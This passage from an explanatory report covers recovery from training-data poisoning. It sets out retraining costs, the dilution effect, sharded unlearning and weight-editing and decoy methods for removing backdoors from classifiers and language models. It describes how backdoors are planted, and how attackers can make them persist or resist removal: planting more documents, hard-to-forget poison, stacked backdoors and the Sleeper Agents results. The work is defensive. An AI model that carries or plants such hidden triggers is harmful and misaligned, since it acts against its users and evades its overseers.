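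Next, the team rebuilds the dataset by removing the 910 confirmed labels and the 650 suspicious ones, which together make up 0.016% of the bank's ten million payments. Removing too much usually does less harm than removing too little. Li and colleagues found that retraining worked surprisingly well when the list of suspected poison included many clean images, while some methods that edit the existing model made it much less accurate. The bank should still check whether the suspicious payments come mostly from one small group of customers, since removing them might make the new model less accurate for that group.

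Deleting the false labels isn't enough if other data depends on them. A fraud model may use figures such as the share of a shop's past payments that customers disputed, and the false labels made that share look lower than it was. The bank has to recalculate these figures and remove the false labels from its test sample.

When retraining, the team should keep the old settings and change only the data. Even so, the result won't be the old model with only the backdoor removed. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that training involves a lot of chance. The computer draws small batches of data in random order, and processors working in parallel may finish in a different order each time. Two runs on identical data can therefore produce different weights, so comparing the new weights with the old ones can't prove that the poison is gone. The new model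 may also make mistakes that the old one didn't.

A language model then has to go through every later stage again, including fine-tuning and the safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. If a company's departments have built twelve specialised versions on the poisoned base, someone has to rebuild all twelve. The team can hand the models over for testing only after this work is finished.

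### Which stage causes the delay

If the team finishes each stage before starting the next, the total delay is a simple sum:

delay = tracing + cleaning + training + validation + release

The table gives illustrative figures, in days, for the bank's model and two language models. The training times for the language models come from the calculation in the next part, plus an allowance for the later stages. The other figures are assumptions.

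| Stage | Bank's fraud model | 13 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Cleaning | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Training | 0.25 | 5 | 80 |
| Validation | 15 | 14 | 30 |
| Release | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | about 28 | 41 | 161 |

Training takes up about half of the delay for the largest model, an eighth for the middle one and less than a hundredth for the bank's. The bank would have its new model on about 13 October. Until then it would pay its reviewers $25,000 a day, or about $700,000 in all, on top of whatever the criminals still steal.

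Training the model twice as fast would save the bank three hours, worth about $3,000 in reviewers' pay. Cutting a week from validation would save $175,000, but less testing would make the bank more likely to release a bad model. Better provenance records could shorten tracing without that risk.

### The computing bill

The amount of computing needed to train a language model is roughly:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

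Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Producing the output takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens, so training it took about 2 × 10²² operations. If each Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) made for AI, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 14,000 GPU-hours, or 55 hours on 256 GPUs if nothing breaks down.

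EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the price of renting an H100 at $2.95 an hour in late November 2026. At that price the run costs about $41,500, less than two days' pay for the bank's reviewers. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the average for completed rentals in mid-October was $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The run would cost about $38,600 at the lower price and $49,700 at the higher one.

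Newer chips are faster but not always cheaper for the same job. A B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, so it would save money only if it worked more than 3.2 times as fast as an H100. Prices can also change quickly. The H200's rose by 14.7% in one week, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden surplus. A company should recalculate the cost when it needs to retrain rather than rely on an old estimate in its response plan.

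The cost rises steeply with model size, because developers usually train larger models on more text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 1,800 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter model. Training it takes 25 million GPU-hours, or 65 days on 16,000 GPUs, and costs about $74 million at the November H100 price. This estimate covers one successful pretraining run and excludes staff, breakdowns and later stages, but the developer already knows which settings work and doesn't have to repeat the original experiments.

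Fine-tuning is far cheaper than pretraining. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of examples takes about half an hour on a single GPU at the same speed. A team that can show the poison entered during fine-tuning may therefore avoid almost all of the computing bill, which is a good reason to finish working out when the attack happened before ordering a new pretraining run.

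A developer that owns its GPUs doesn't pay rent for them, but retraining still delays its other work. If 16,000 GPUs spend 65 days rebuilding an old model, they can't train its successor. The developer might prefer to remove the poison from the successor's training data and never rebuild the old model. That saves a training run, but containment then has to last until the successor is ready. This approach makes sense if the successor is due in two months and containment works well, but much less sense if the old model could cause serious harm in the meantime.

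A team can also save time by starting to train before tracing is complete. If the investigators need another ten days and find no more poison, the new model will be ready up to ten days earlier. If they do find more, the team has to start again and loses the computing already done, but it still finishes no later than if it had waited. The bank would lose a few hours of computer time and the owner of the 13-billion-parameter model at most $41,500, so both should start early. Ten wasted days on 16,000 GPUs would cost about $11 million, so the developer of the largest model might reasonably wait.

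### Retraining from an incomplete list

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when a team retrains after finding only some of the poison. They planted a backdoor like the one in BadNets by adding a few white pixels to 500 of 50,000 small photos and giving all 500 the same label. They then retrained the model from scratch with 10% of the poisoned photos removed, then 20%, and so on up to all of them, and measured how often each new model correctly classified photos with the white pixels.

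Retraining brought no improvement when the developer had found less than 80% of the poison. Even finding 80% wasn't enough, although that left only 100 poisoned photos, or 0.2% of the training data. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they poisoned only 0.2% of the data at the start. Retraining also did poorly on medical scans of lymph nodes until the developer had found most of the poison.

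When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half of the cat and dog photos, without adding a trigger, each further batch of bad labels they removed made the retrained model more accurate. Partial cleaning is therefore worthwhile for careless or biased labelling, but may achieve nothing against a backdoor. The bank's case looks more like a backdoor, because the shop's identity acts as the trigger.

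Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, ran similar tests in which the developer knew of anything from one poisoned image to all of them. On average, retraining corrected 40.68% of the poison's effect. That average includes the cases in which the developer knew of every poisoned image, so it probably overstates how much retraining would correct for a team that has found only a few.

A team could use the poison it has found to train a detector for the rest. Goel and colleagues think this should work when the manipulation is simple and the team has many examples. But they cite theoretical results suggesting that detection may be impossible with few examples of a well-hidden manipulation. In their main test, the team would have at most 500 examples to learn from, and each photo consists of 3,072 numbers.

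For language models, the number of poisoned documents left in the data may matter more than the percentage removed. If an attacker planted N documents and the investigators found a share r of them, N × (1 − r) remain. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 250 documents created a backdoor and 100 did not. The last column of the table shows how much of the poison a team would have to find to get down to 100:

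| Documents planted | Left after finding 90% | Share the team must find to leave 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 60% |
| 500 | 50 | 80% |
| 2,500 | 250 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 2,500 | 99.6% |

An attacker who expects good tracing can plant more poisoned documents. If the attacker plants 2,500, a team that finds 90% of them and pays for a complete new training run could still get the same backdoor from the remaining 250. The evidence that 250 can be enough comes from the gibberish backdoor, though, and the same number left over from an attack like Hu and colleagues' on agents might do little.

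The bank can measure the threshold for the attack against it, because each training run takes only six hours. It starts with the cleaned data, puts back 50 of the known false labels for one shop, trains a test model, and checks whether the model treats the shop as trustworthy. Then it repeats the test with 100, 200 and 400 labels. The investigators estimated that they had missed at least 34 labels. Those 34 probably don't matter if the result changes only at 400, but the investigators should keep searching if 50 are enough to change it.

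The developer of a large model can't afford such a series at full size, but can run it on a smaller model. Training one with 600 million parameters on 12 billion tokens takes about 30 GPU-hours and costs less than $90. But Hu and colleagues found that some backdoors work better in larger models, so a small model passing the test doesn't show that the large one is safe.

### Why adding clean data is no substitute

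If a team doubts its list of poisoned examples, diluting the remaining poison with clean data may not help. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that this would achieve little in pretraining, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can make the problem worse in fine-tuning.

Researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 lists containing no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After fine-tuning on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. The extra training time doesn't explain the change, because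 training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model can't tell whether the name Michael or the number task goes with the German-speaking author, because the two always occur together in the 5,000 lists. On their account, training tends to link German to the task, which is more prominent than the name but doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without any link to German, so the model links German to the name instead and speaks it whenever the name appears.

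They express this idea in a formula for L, the share of the hidden behaviour that the model shows when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The researchers illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76.

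Removing poison has the opposite effect. If the team keeps the 100,000 clean examples, removing 90% of the poison lowers L to 0.25, and removing 99% lowers it to 0.03. The formula is only a rough guide and doesn't explain, for example, why a very large amount of poison sometimes works without any clean data.

The effect occurs with images as well as number lists. In one test, Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. A small classifier trained on these learned to misread patched digits from 0 to 4, but it called other patched digits a 7 only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 ordinary, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data spread the backdoor to those other digits, which had never been poisoned, and raised the figure to 60.5%.

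This creates a risk for a team that replaces only part of a bad batch with clean examples in the same format. In another version of the German experiment, the researchers kept the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. When all the lists were poisoned, the model never answered in German. With 30% poisoned, it answered in German 58.7% of the time when the trigger was present. A team that replaced 70% of such a batch with clean lists could therefore turn ineffective poison into a working backdoor.

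A team can't clear a suspicious batch by training a test model on that batch alone, because the batch's effect depends on what else is in the training set. For the same reason, data that passes screening can still cause harm.

The number lists also matter for the later stages of retraining, since developers often have an existing model write fine-tuning examples for a new one. If the poisoned model wrote some of them, the team should discard those examples even if they look harmless. Earlier research that Clarke and colleagues cite found that this hidden transfer occurs only when both models start from the same weights. The risk is therefore higher for a team that returns to an old checkpoint than for one that starts from new random weights.

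These results may not apply to every case of poisoning. Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, and they didn't test pretraining. The clean data also had to resemble the poison. When they replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the model never answered in German. In an earlier study that they cite, taking a quarter of the data from a clean source almost eliminated a similar hidden effect. Adding clean data might therefore help, do nothing or do harm, and a team that hasn't found the trigger can't easily tell which has happened.

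### Splitting the data in advance

A developer can make later retraining cheaper by organising its training differently from the start. Bourtoule and colleagues designed a method for this called SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. They had privacy requests in mind, in which a customer asks a company to delete their data, and explicitly left poisoning out of their study. The method works like this:

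1. Divide the training data at random into separate parts, called shards, and divide each shard into slices.
2. Train a separate model on each shard. Start with its first slice, save the weights, add the second slice, train further, save again, and continue to the last slice.
3. Give every new input to all the models and let them vote on the answer.
4. To delete an item, find the model that learned from it, return to the weights saved before its slice, and retrain that model from there without the item.

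With 20 shards, deleting one item affects only a twentieth of the training data. Slicing makes retraining up to 1.5 times faster again on average, because the model doesn't always have to start from the beginning. The researchers tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| Training data | Items deleted | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 percentage points |
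| Photos of house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 percentage points |
| 1.28 million photos in 1,000 classes | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

The accuracy figure in the last row counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's top five guesses. Accuracy drops so much because each model is trained on only about 64 photos of each class. Starting from a model pretrained on other photos reduces the drop. In a test with 100 classes and ten shards, the first guess was still about 4 percentage points less accurate than without sharding. But a poisoned starting model would pass its backdoor to every shard's model.

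The savings shrink quickly as the number of deleted items grows. If K items are scattered at random over S shards, the expected share of the data that needs retraining is about:

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ

With 20 shards, SISA requires retraining an average of 5% of them to delete one item, 34% for eight items and 86% for 39. For 250 items, the chance that any shard contains none of them is about 1 in 18,500, so the developer almost certainly has to retrain every shard. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also lists simultaneous deletions from several shards as a weakness of SISA. The method suits occasional privacy requests much better than poisoning attacks, which usually involve many items.

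Using more shards doesn't solve this, because it lowers accuracy. Limiting the effect of 250 poisoned items to about 5% of the data would take 5,000 shards, and even on the simpler tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues saw accuracy fall by more than 5 percentage points once they used more than 20.

Slicing by date doesn't help much either if the poisoning is old. Suppose the bank had divided its year of payments into twelve monthly slices, from October to September. The false labels began in February, so the bank could keep the weights saved at the end of January. But the early stages of training are the shortest, because they use the least data. If the model makes the same number of passes through the data at each stage, the bank still has to repeat 87% of the training.

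Grouping data by source is more promising. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest putting items likely to need deleting into the same shards. If the bank kept all payments to any one shop in a single shard, the criminals' first two shops could affect at most two of 20 models. The bank could retrain those two, and until then the other 18 would outvote them. Grouping by source wouldn't work against 250 comments on 250 unrelated websites, and each model might be worse at judging payments to shops it wasn't trained on.

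Even when poison is spread across every shard, splitting the data might weaken the attack. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered over 20 shards, each model trains on only 12 or 13, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. They didn't test models trained this way, though, and an attacker could respond by planting 20 times as many documents. The developer would also have to run 20 language models for every request and combine their answers, which a simple vote can't do for a page of text.

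SISA, like ordinary retraining, depends on a complete list of poisoned items. Goel and colleagues point out that it removes only the items the developer has identified. Any poison the investigators missed stays in its shard, and the model for that shard learns from it again.

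## Removing poison without full retraining

In the earlier estimate, retraining a 400-billion-parameter model cost about $74 million, and its developer waited 161 days for the replacement. The new model could still have the same backdoor if investigators had missed some of the poison. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to repair the existing weights. Much of this work is called machine unlearning: changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain data.

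The repairs a team can try depend mostly on what it knows about the poisoning. Some methods need a full list of the poisoned items, and others can work from part of it. A company that downloaded a poisoned model has no such list. It may know the trigger, or at least what the attacker wanted, but often it knows neither.

### With a full list of the poisoned items

Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining without the listed items. One exact method, SISA, splits the training data into shards. Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights directly, which leaves some error. One approximate method, SCRUB, alternates between training passes on the listed items to make the model forget them and passes on the remaining data to preserve what else it has learned.

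In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared 23 unlearning methods on common tests, including poison removal. They poisoned 5,000 of 50,000 small photos, trained an image classifier on the whole set, and gave each method the complete list of poisoned photos. In one attack, they added a patch to the photos and labelled them all as one class. In the other, they swapped labels between pairs of classes, without a trigger.

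Most methods removed the backdoor and kept the classifier accurate, but five failed. After one of them, FCS, the attack still succeeded 35% of the time. Another, L-CODEC, made the classifier put every photo in the attacker's class, so accuracy fell to 10% and the attack succeeded nearly every time.

The methods ranked differently on swapped labels. When the researchers swapped only 2,500 labels, FCS was among the best methods. Several others restored accuracy on ordinary photos, but the classifier still gave the poisoned photos their swapped labels. One of these, ℓ1-sparsity, had the best balance of all the methods when the researchers swapped 5,000 labels. A team therefore has to test a repair against the attack it faces rather than choose a method by its reputation.

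The methods varied as much in speed as in success. In a related test with 1,000 photos to forget, SCRUB took 3% as long as retraining, while L-CODEC took eight times as long as retraining. A third method, Amnesiac, needed 428 gigabytes of weight changes saved during the original training, so a developer who hadn't saved them couldn't use it.

An attacker can also design poison that is slow to remove. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, attacked an unlearning system for linear models, which make predictions from a weighted sum of their inputs. The system uses the influence formula from data tracing to estimate where the weights would have ended up without an item, and moves them there. This is about a thousand times faster than retraining. Each move is slightly off, so the system keeps an upper limit, β, on the accumulated error and retrains from scratch once β passes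 a threshold. After each removal it updates β like this:

β ← β + γ ‖X‖ ‖Δθ‖ ‖XΔθ‖

Here X is the remaining data, Δθ is the change in the weights, γ is a constant that depends on the loss function, and the bars denote size. Because Δθ appears twice, an item that moves the weights ten times as far in the same direction adds a hundred times as much to β. A system that could remove 10,000 ordinary items before retraining could remove only about 100 items like this.

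The attacker starts with genuine examples, keeps their labels and makes small changes to the inputs to increase β as much as possible. Marchant and colleagues were considering privacy requests, in which the attacker submits data and later asks the company to delete it. A responder who deleted the same items as suspected poison would trigger the same retraining.

The attack wastes computing time but doesn't leave a bad model behind, since retraining removes the items properly. The bank would lose six hours, but a company whose response plan relied on fast unlearning would lose much more. Methods without an error limit can't be forced to retrain this way, but they also give no warning when their errors build up.

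### With only part of the list

In the tests by Schoepf and colleagues, where retraining from partial lists corrected only about 41% of the poison's effect, their repair method, Potion, corrected 93.72%. It works as follows:

1. Estimate how important each weight is to the known poison and, separately, to the whole training set. A weight is important if a small change to it changes the model's output a lot.
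2. Select the weights whose importance to the known poison is more than α times their importance to the whole set.
3. Shrink each selected weight. If its importance is 50 for the poison and 2 for the whole set, it keeps 2/50, or 4%, of its value.
4. Check how often the model still gives the attacker's labels to the known poison. If it does so too often, lower α and repeat from step 2.

The undiscovered poison is still in the training set during step 1, but it made up at most 2% of the data in these tests and barely affected the averages. Shrinking the weights that respond to the known examples also weakens the response to the undiscovered ones, because both contain the same trigger. The method involves no further training, so the model can't relearn the backdoor.

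Steps 2 and 3 come from an older method called SSD, which often damaged the model. In Potion, Schoepf and colleagues made two changes. The first was to remove the squaring from the measure of importance. A later version of SSD used the squared size of the model's output, which produced more extreme values. If a weight's importance to the whole set wrongly comes out close to zero, the ratio in step 2 becomes very large and the method shrinks a weight that the model needs.

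Potion's other change is to stop once the model's agreement with the attacker's labels on the known poison has dropped to a fifth of its original level. This is a better guide than accuracy on the training set, which should fall when the repair works, because the undiscovered poison still carries the attacker's labels and a repaired model predicts those labels less often. Pushing agreement to zero would do harm, since some of the attacker's labels are correct. If the attacker labels every poisoned photo "aeroplane", the model should still give that label to the ones that do show aeroplanes.

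These changes cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Given only one poisoned photo, Potion still corrected 68% of the poison's effect. An unrepaired model scored 18% on the same scale because it still classified some triggered photos correctly. On one dataset with 500 poisoned photos, the repair took 11 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for retraining.

A team with an incomplete list may therefore do better to repair the old model than to train a new one. But all these tests used image classifiers, so they don't show that the method works on a language model.

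### With the trigger but no training data

The obvious way to use a known trigger is to add it to ordinary prompts, pair them with normal answers and fine-tune the model on these pairs. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) found in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* that this left an average attack success rate of almost 30%. Their method, NEEDLE, edits the weights without training.

Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Kim and colleagues average a layer's activations over responses to triggered prompts, do the same for ordinary prompts, and take the difference. After a small adjustment, this difference gives the direction b in which the trigger pushes the model. The simplest repair, called orthogonalisation, changes the weights so that no layer can add anything in that direction.

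This turned out to have a side effect. The backdoor direction overlaps with the directions a model uses when it refuses harmful requests. In one test, removing b alone made the model answer 14 percentage points more of them. NEEDLE therefore identifies four refusal directions, written together as R, and keeps only the part of b that lies outside them:

u = b − RRᵀb

It then replaces a layer's output weights W with:

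W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Suppose there are only two dimensions and refusal lies along the first. The backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8), and a layer produces (2, 1), which has a backdoor component of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting that component directly gives (0.8, −0.6), which reduces the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE instead subtracts a multiple of u = (0, 0.8) and gets (2, −1.5). The backdoor component is then 2 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.8 = 0, and the refusal component is still 2.

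Edits to early layers change the inputs to later layers, so NEEDLE works through the layers in order and corrects the refusal part at each step. With this correction, harmful answers in the same test rose by about 6 points instead of 14.

Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma and Qwen, with six backdoors each. The backdoors made the model insult the user, refuse a harmless request or insert a secret key into code. The table gives averages over the six backdoors. Ability is the model's score on standard tests relative to its score before the repair. The last two columns give the change, in percentage points, in how often the model answered harmful requests.

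| Repair | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Ability, Gemma | Ability, Qwen | Harmful answers, Gemma | Harmful answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% | −0.5% | −0.7% | +4.0 | −3.7 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger | 29.4% | 29.6% | +0.7% | +1.9% | +6.0 | +3.4 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary prompts | 69.3% | 65.4% | +0.8% | +2.0% | +1.4 | −2.4 |
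| CROW | 5.0% | 63.3% | −14.8% | −4.5% | +19.8 | +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | 27.8% | +1.6% | +3.9% | +6.5 | +1.4 |

The last three methods don't use the trigger, so the fairest comparison is between NEEDLE and fine-tuning with the trigger, and neither was consistently better. NEEDLE stopped the secret-key backdoor completely on both models, whereas fine-tuning left it working at least 84% of the time. Against the backdoor that refused harmless requests, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate to 0.5%, while NEEDLE left it as high as 15.5%. That backdoor works by producing refusals, which NEEDLE is designed to preserve. But in those cases fine-tuning also raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered by 12 to 19 percentage points, which a team checking only the attack success rate would miss.

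NEEDLE works without the training data or a clean copy of the model, so it suits a company that downloaded its model. But it depends on the team finding the whole trigger. A team that has identified only the trigger word "Biden" should also check the repaired model with other politicians' names.

### With neither the data nor the trigger

A team that doesn't know the attacker's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a trigger it chooses, then train the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors work in similar ways inside the model, this training may also remove the attacker's backdoor.

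Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found some support for this idea in backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Triggers as different as a nonsense word and a Shakespearean style shifted activations in the middle and later layers in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means identical.

They then tested decoys on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 examples to plant the decoy and another 200 to remove it. The attacker's backdoor worked on 55% to 93% of harmful requests before the treatment and at most 7% afterwards. Helpfulness, which another model scored from 0 to 10, rose slightly for Llama but fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 for Mistral. The method also worked on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

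However, the decoy had to share the attack's aim. A decoy that made the model insult people barely weakened a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several decoys with different aims when the attacker's aim is unknown, but that would take more computing and might damage the model more.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) examines how removing one backdoor affects others. The researchers used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and planted eight backdoors in most of them, each with a trigger of three unusual words. Some backdoors made the model switch to French, German or capital letters, while others made it write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then trained each model to ignore one trigger and tested the others.

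In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also removed the French one, while removing the "Bob" backdoor hardly affected the French one. Almost nothing removed the fixed-sentence backdoors except training against them directly. Training for the same time on clean text had no effect on any of the eight backdoors. The pattern also held in Gaperon, a family of models whose developers planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, so it isn't limited to backdoors added at the end of training.

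Bouger and colleagues could largely explain these results by comparing changes inside the model. Removing one backdoor suppressed another when it changed the model's components by about as much as removing the second directly did. In the Llama and Qwen models, the correlation between this measure and the remaining attack success was about 0.9. Responders can't use the measure as a test because calculating it requires the trigger of the backdoor they are looking for. The eight triggers also had the same form, so the models may simply have learned to ignore strings of three odd words.

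*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test of decoys against truly different backdoors. It used one 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, as an agent that manages files, email and bank accounts. The triggers were a location such as Reykjavik, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal tone. Each could set off any of seven actions, including transferring money and deleting files. The backdoors worked almost every time the trigger was present and never without it.

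The researchers planted an "unknown" backdoor, then a decoy with a different trigger and action, in 115 combinations. Planting the decoy alone erased about 56% of the unknown backdoors. In about 19% of combinations the old trigger now set off the decoy's action, in 10% the old attack worked less often, and in 15% it survived intact. The old attack never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations. The experiment's design may partly explain this, because the agent learned to write the same phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", for every trigger of one type before acting.

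Huang and colleagues then trained the agent to ignore the decoy's trigger, which removed nearly all the surviving backdoors. The old attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of the 40 runs they report in detail. Teaching the agent to carry on with the user's task worked better (21 of 22 runs) than teaching it to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action (14 of 18). Teaching it to carry on lowered its success rate on ordinary jobs by about four percentage points. Before any fine-tuning, the model had completed only 50% to 69% of those jobs.

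Planting several backdoors at once made them harder to remove. When two to four shared a model, a decoy alone removed only about 36% of them. Training the agent to ignore the decoy then removed 19 of 21 backdoors. In a separate test, the defender knew one of the original triggers, and removing that backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others.

A successfully repaired agent still recognised its old trigger, though it no longer acted on it. The researchers gave the agent the trigger and used a tool that shows which words each layer is steering the model towards. The agent did its job normally, but words connected with the trigger still appeared in the middle layers. This leaves open whether later fine-tuning could bring the action back.

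Huang and colleagues describe the decoy's response as benign, but in their illustrated example the response is to send a file to an outsider. Rerouting makes this worse, because the attacker's trigger may start to set off the decoy. A team using this method should give the decoy a harmless action and keep the model out of service until the decoy is removed.

A decoy with a different aim from the attack failed in Iwahana's study but usually worked in Huang's. One possible reason is that Huang's backdoors were more alike than their actions suggest. All of them made the agent announce a trigger and run a fixed command before returning to its task. Insulting a user and complying with a harmful request have much less in common. If this is right, a decoy works best when the team guesses the general form of the attack, even if the details are wrong.

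Decoys can also erase things the owner wants to keep. *BackFlush* plants and removes extra data in a similar way, and reports an attack success rate of about 1% afterwards. Its first version, which used a standard unlearning technique, also destroyed the model's watermark, a hidden signature that lets the owner prove the model's origin. A watermark works much like a backdoor, since it produces a set response to a secret input.

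### Backdoors built to survive

All this evidence may not apply to real attacks, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. They chose triggers and actions that were easy to measure, and usually planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, mostly in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. A real attacker would want the backdoor to last and could study the published repairs first.

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), is the best-known warning that further training may not remove a backdoor. As Huang and colleagues summarise it, backdoors survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it not to, may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

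Later work supports the finding about general safety training. When Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to refuse harmful requests without a decoy, three backdoors still worked 24%, 58% and 88% of the time. With a decoy, the same three worked 1% to 7% of the time. Kim and colleagues included triggers modelled on Hubinger's, and NEEDLE reduced the success rates of those attacks to between 0% and 15.5%. So *Sleeper Agents* no longer supports the broad claim that nothing removes such a backdoor. But Kim's team borrowed only the style of trigger and planted it in their own small models. Their method also needs the trigger, which safety training does not.

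Attackers have improved their methods too. Huang and colleagues cite work by Cui and colleagues (2026) on backdoors that survive several rounds of fine-tuning. The poisoned examples push the weights in the same directions as clean ones, so ordinary training does little to undo them. Iwahana and Bouger both raise the possibility that an attacker could design a backdoor to work differently inside the model from any likely decoy, but neither tested it. Planting several backdoors takes no special skill, and in Huang's tests it raised the share of backdoors that outlasted the decoy from 44% to 64%.

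Iwahana tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the evidence on size is a little better than the objection implies, though the largest models are still far bigger. A more serious difficulty is that the researchers could check every repair with the attacker's trigger. A team that doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether its repair worked, as in 35 of Huang's runs, or didn't, as in the other five, and its model will look normal either way.

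### Repair as containment

A repair too unreliable to count as eradication can still reduce the harm while a new model is in training. For the 400-billion-parameter model, training alone takes 80 of the 161 days. A decoy doesn't require tracing the data, so the team could start the repair in the first week.

It would also be cheap. Bouger and colleagues removed a backdoor with 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens. By the earlier formula, training the 400-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take about 140 GPU-hours and cost roughly $400, before testing. Planting a decoy first might triple the cost. Nobody has shown that 20 steps would be enough for a model that size, but a failed attempt would cost very little compared with $74 million.

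A repair that lowers the attack success rate without eliminating it gives less protection when the attacker can easily try again. If the remaining rate is 5% and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. The repair therefore does little to protect a public agent that anyone can prompt for free. It helps more when each attempt uses up a stolen card or risks exposing the attacker. In both cases, the team should keep its filters and reduced permissions in place, because it can't confirm the 5% rate without the trigger.

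The bank has little to gain from a repair, since it can train a new fraud model in six hours. A repaired model would need testing too, because the repair might have changed how the model handles ordinary payments.

A developer who repairs a poisoned model should first save the original weights as evidence, and should start the retraining from clean weights, not the repaired ones. The developer should also not use the repaired model to write training examples for its successor. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on hidden traits through harmless-looking lists of numbers, and a model that keeps traces of the trigger after repair may still do this.

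## Deciding that a replacement model is safe to use

By about 24 September the bank has a newly trained fraud model and has to decide whether to use it. Any developer who has repaired a poisoned language model faces the same decision. A good test score isn't enough to show that the new model is safe, because the poisoned model had good scores too.

### What a clean test result shows

Suppose the bank tests the new model on n randomly chosen payments and finds no failures. If the model fails on a fraction p of such payments, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate is probably below 0.1%.

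This result applies only to payments like those in the sample, and criminals choose their payments deliberately. The first shop received 600 of the ten million payments in the archive, so a random sample of 3,000 would include none of them about 84% of the time. For a shop with 60 payments, the figure is 98%. Even if the sample included one of these payments, an overlooked false label could hide the model's mistake.

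For a language model, random tests are even less likely to contain the trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a three-token trigger could be any of 10¹⁵ sequences, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 31 years. If the tests never contain the trigger, increasing n lowers the bound but provides no information about the backdoor.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

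In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors defeat every practical test, however clever. The proofs assume that certain cryptographic problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, for example in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

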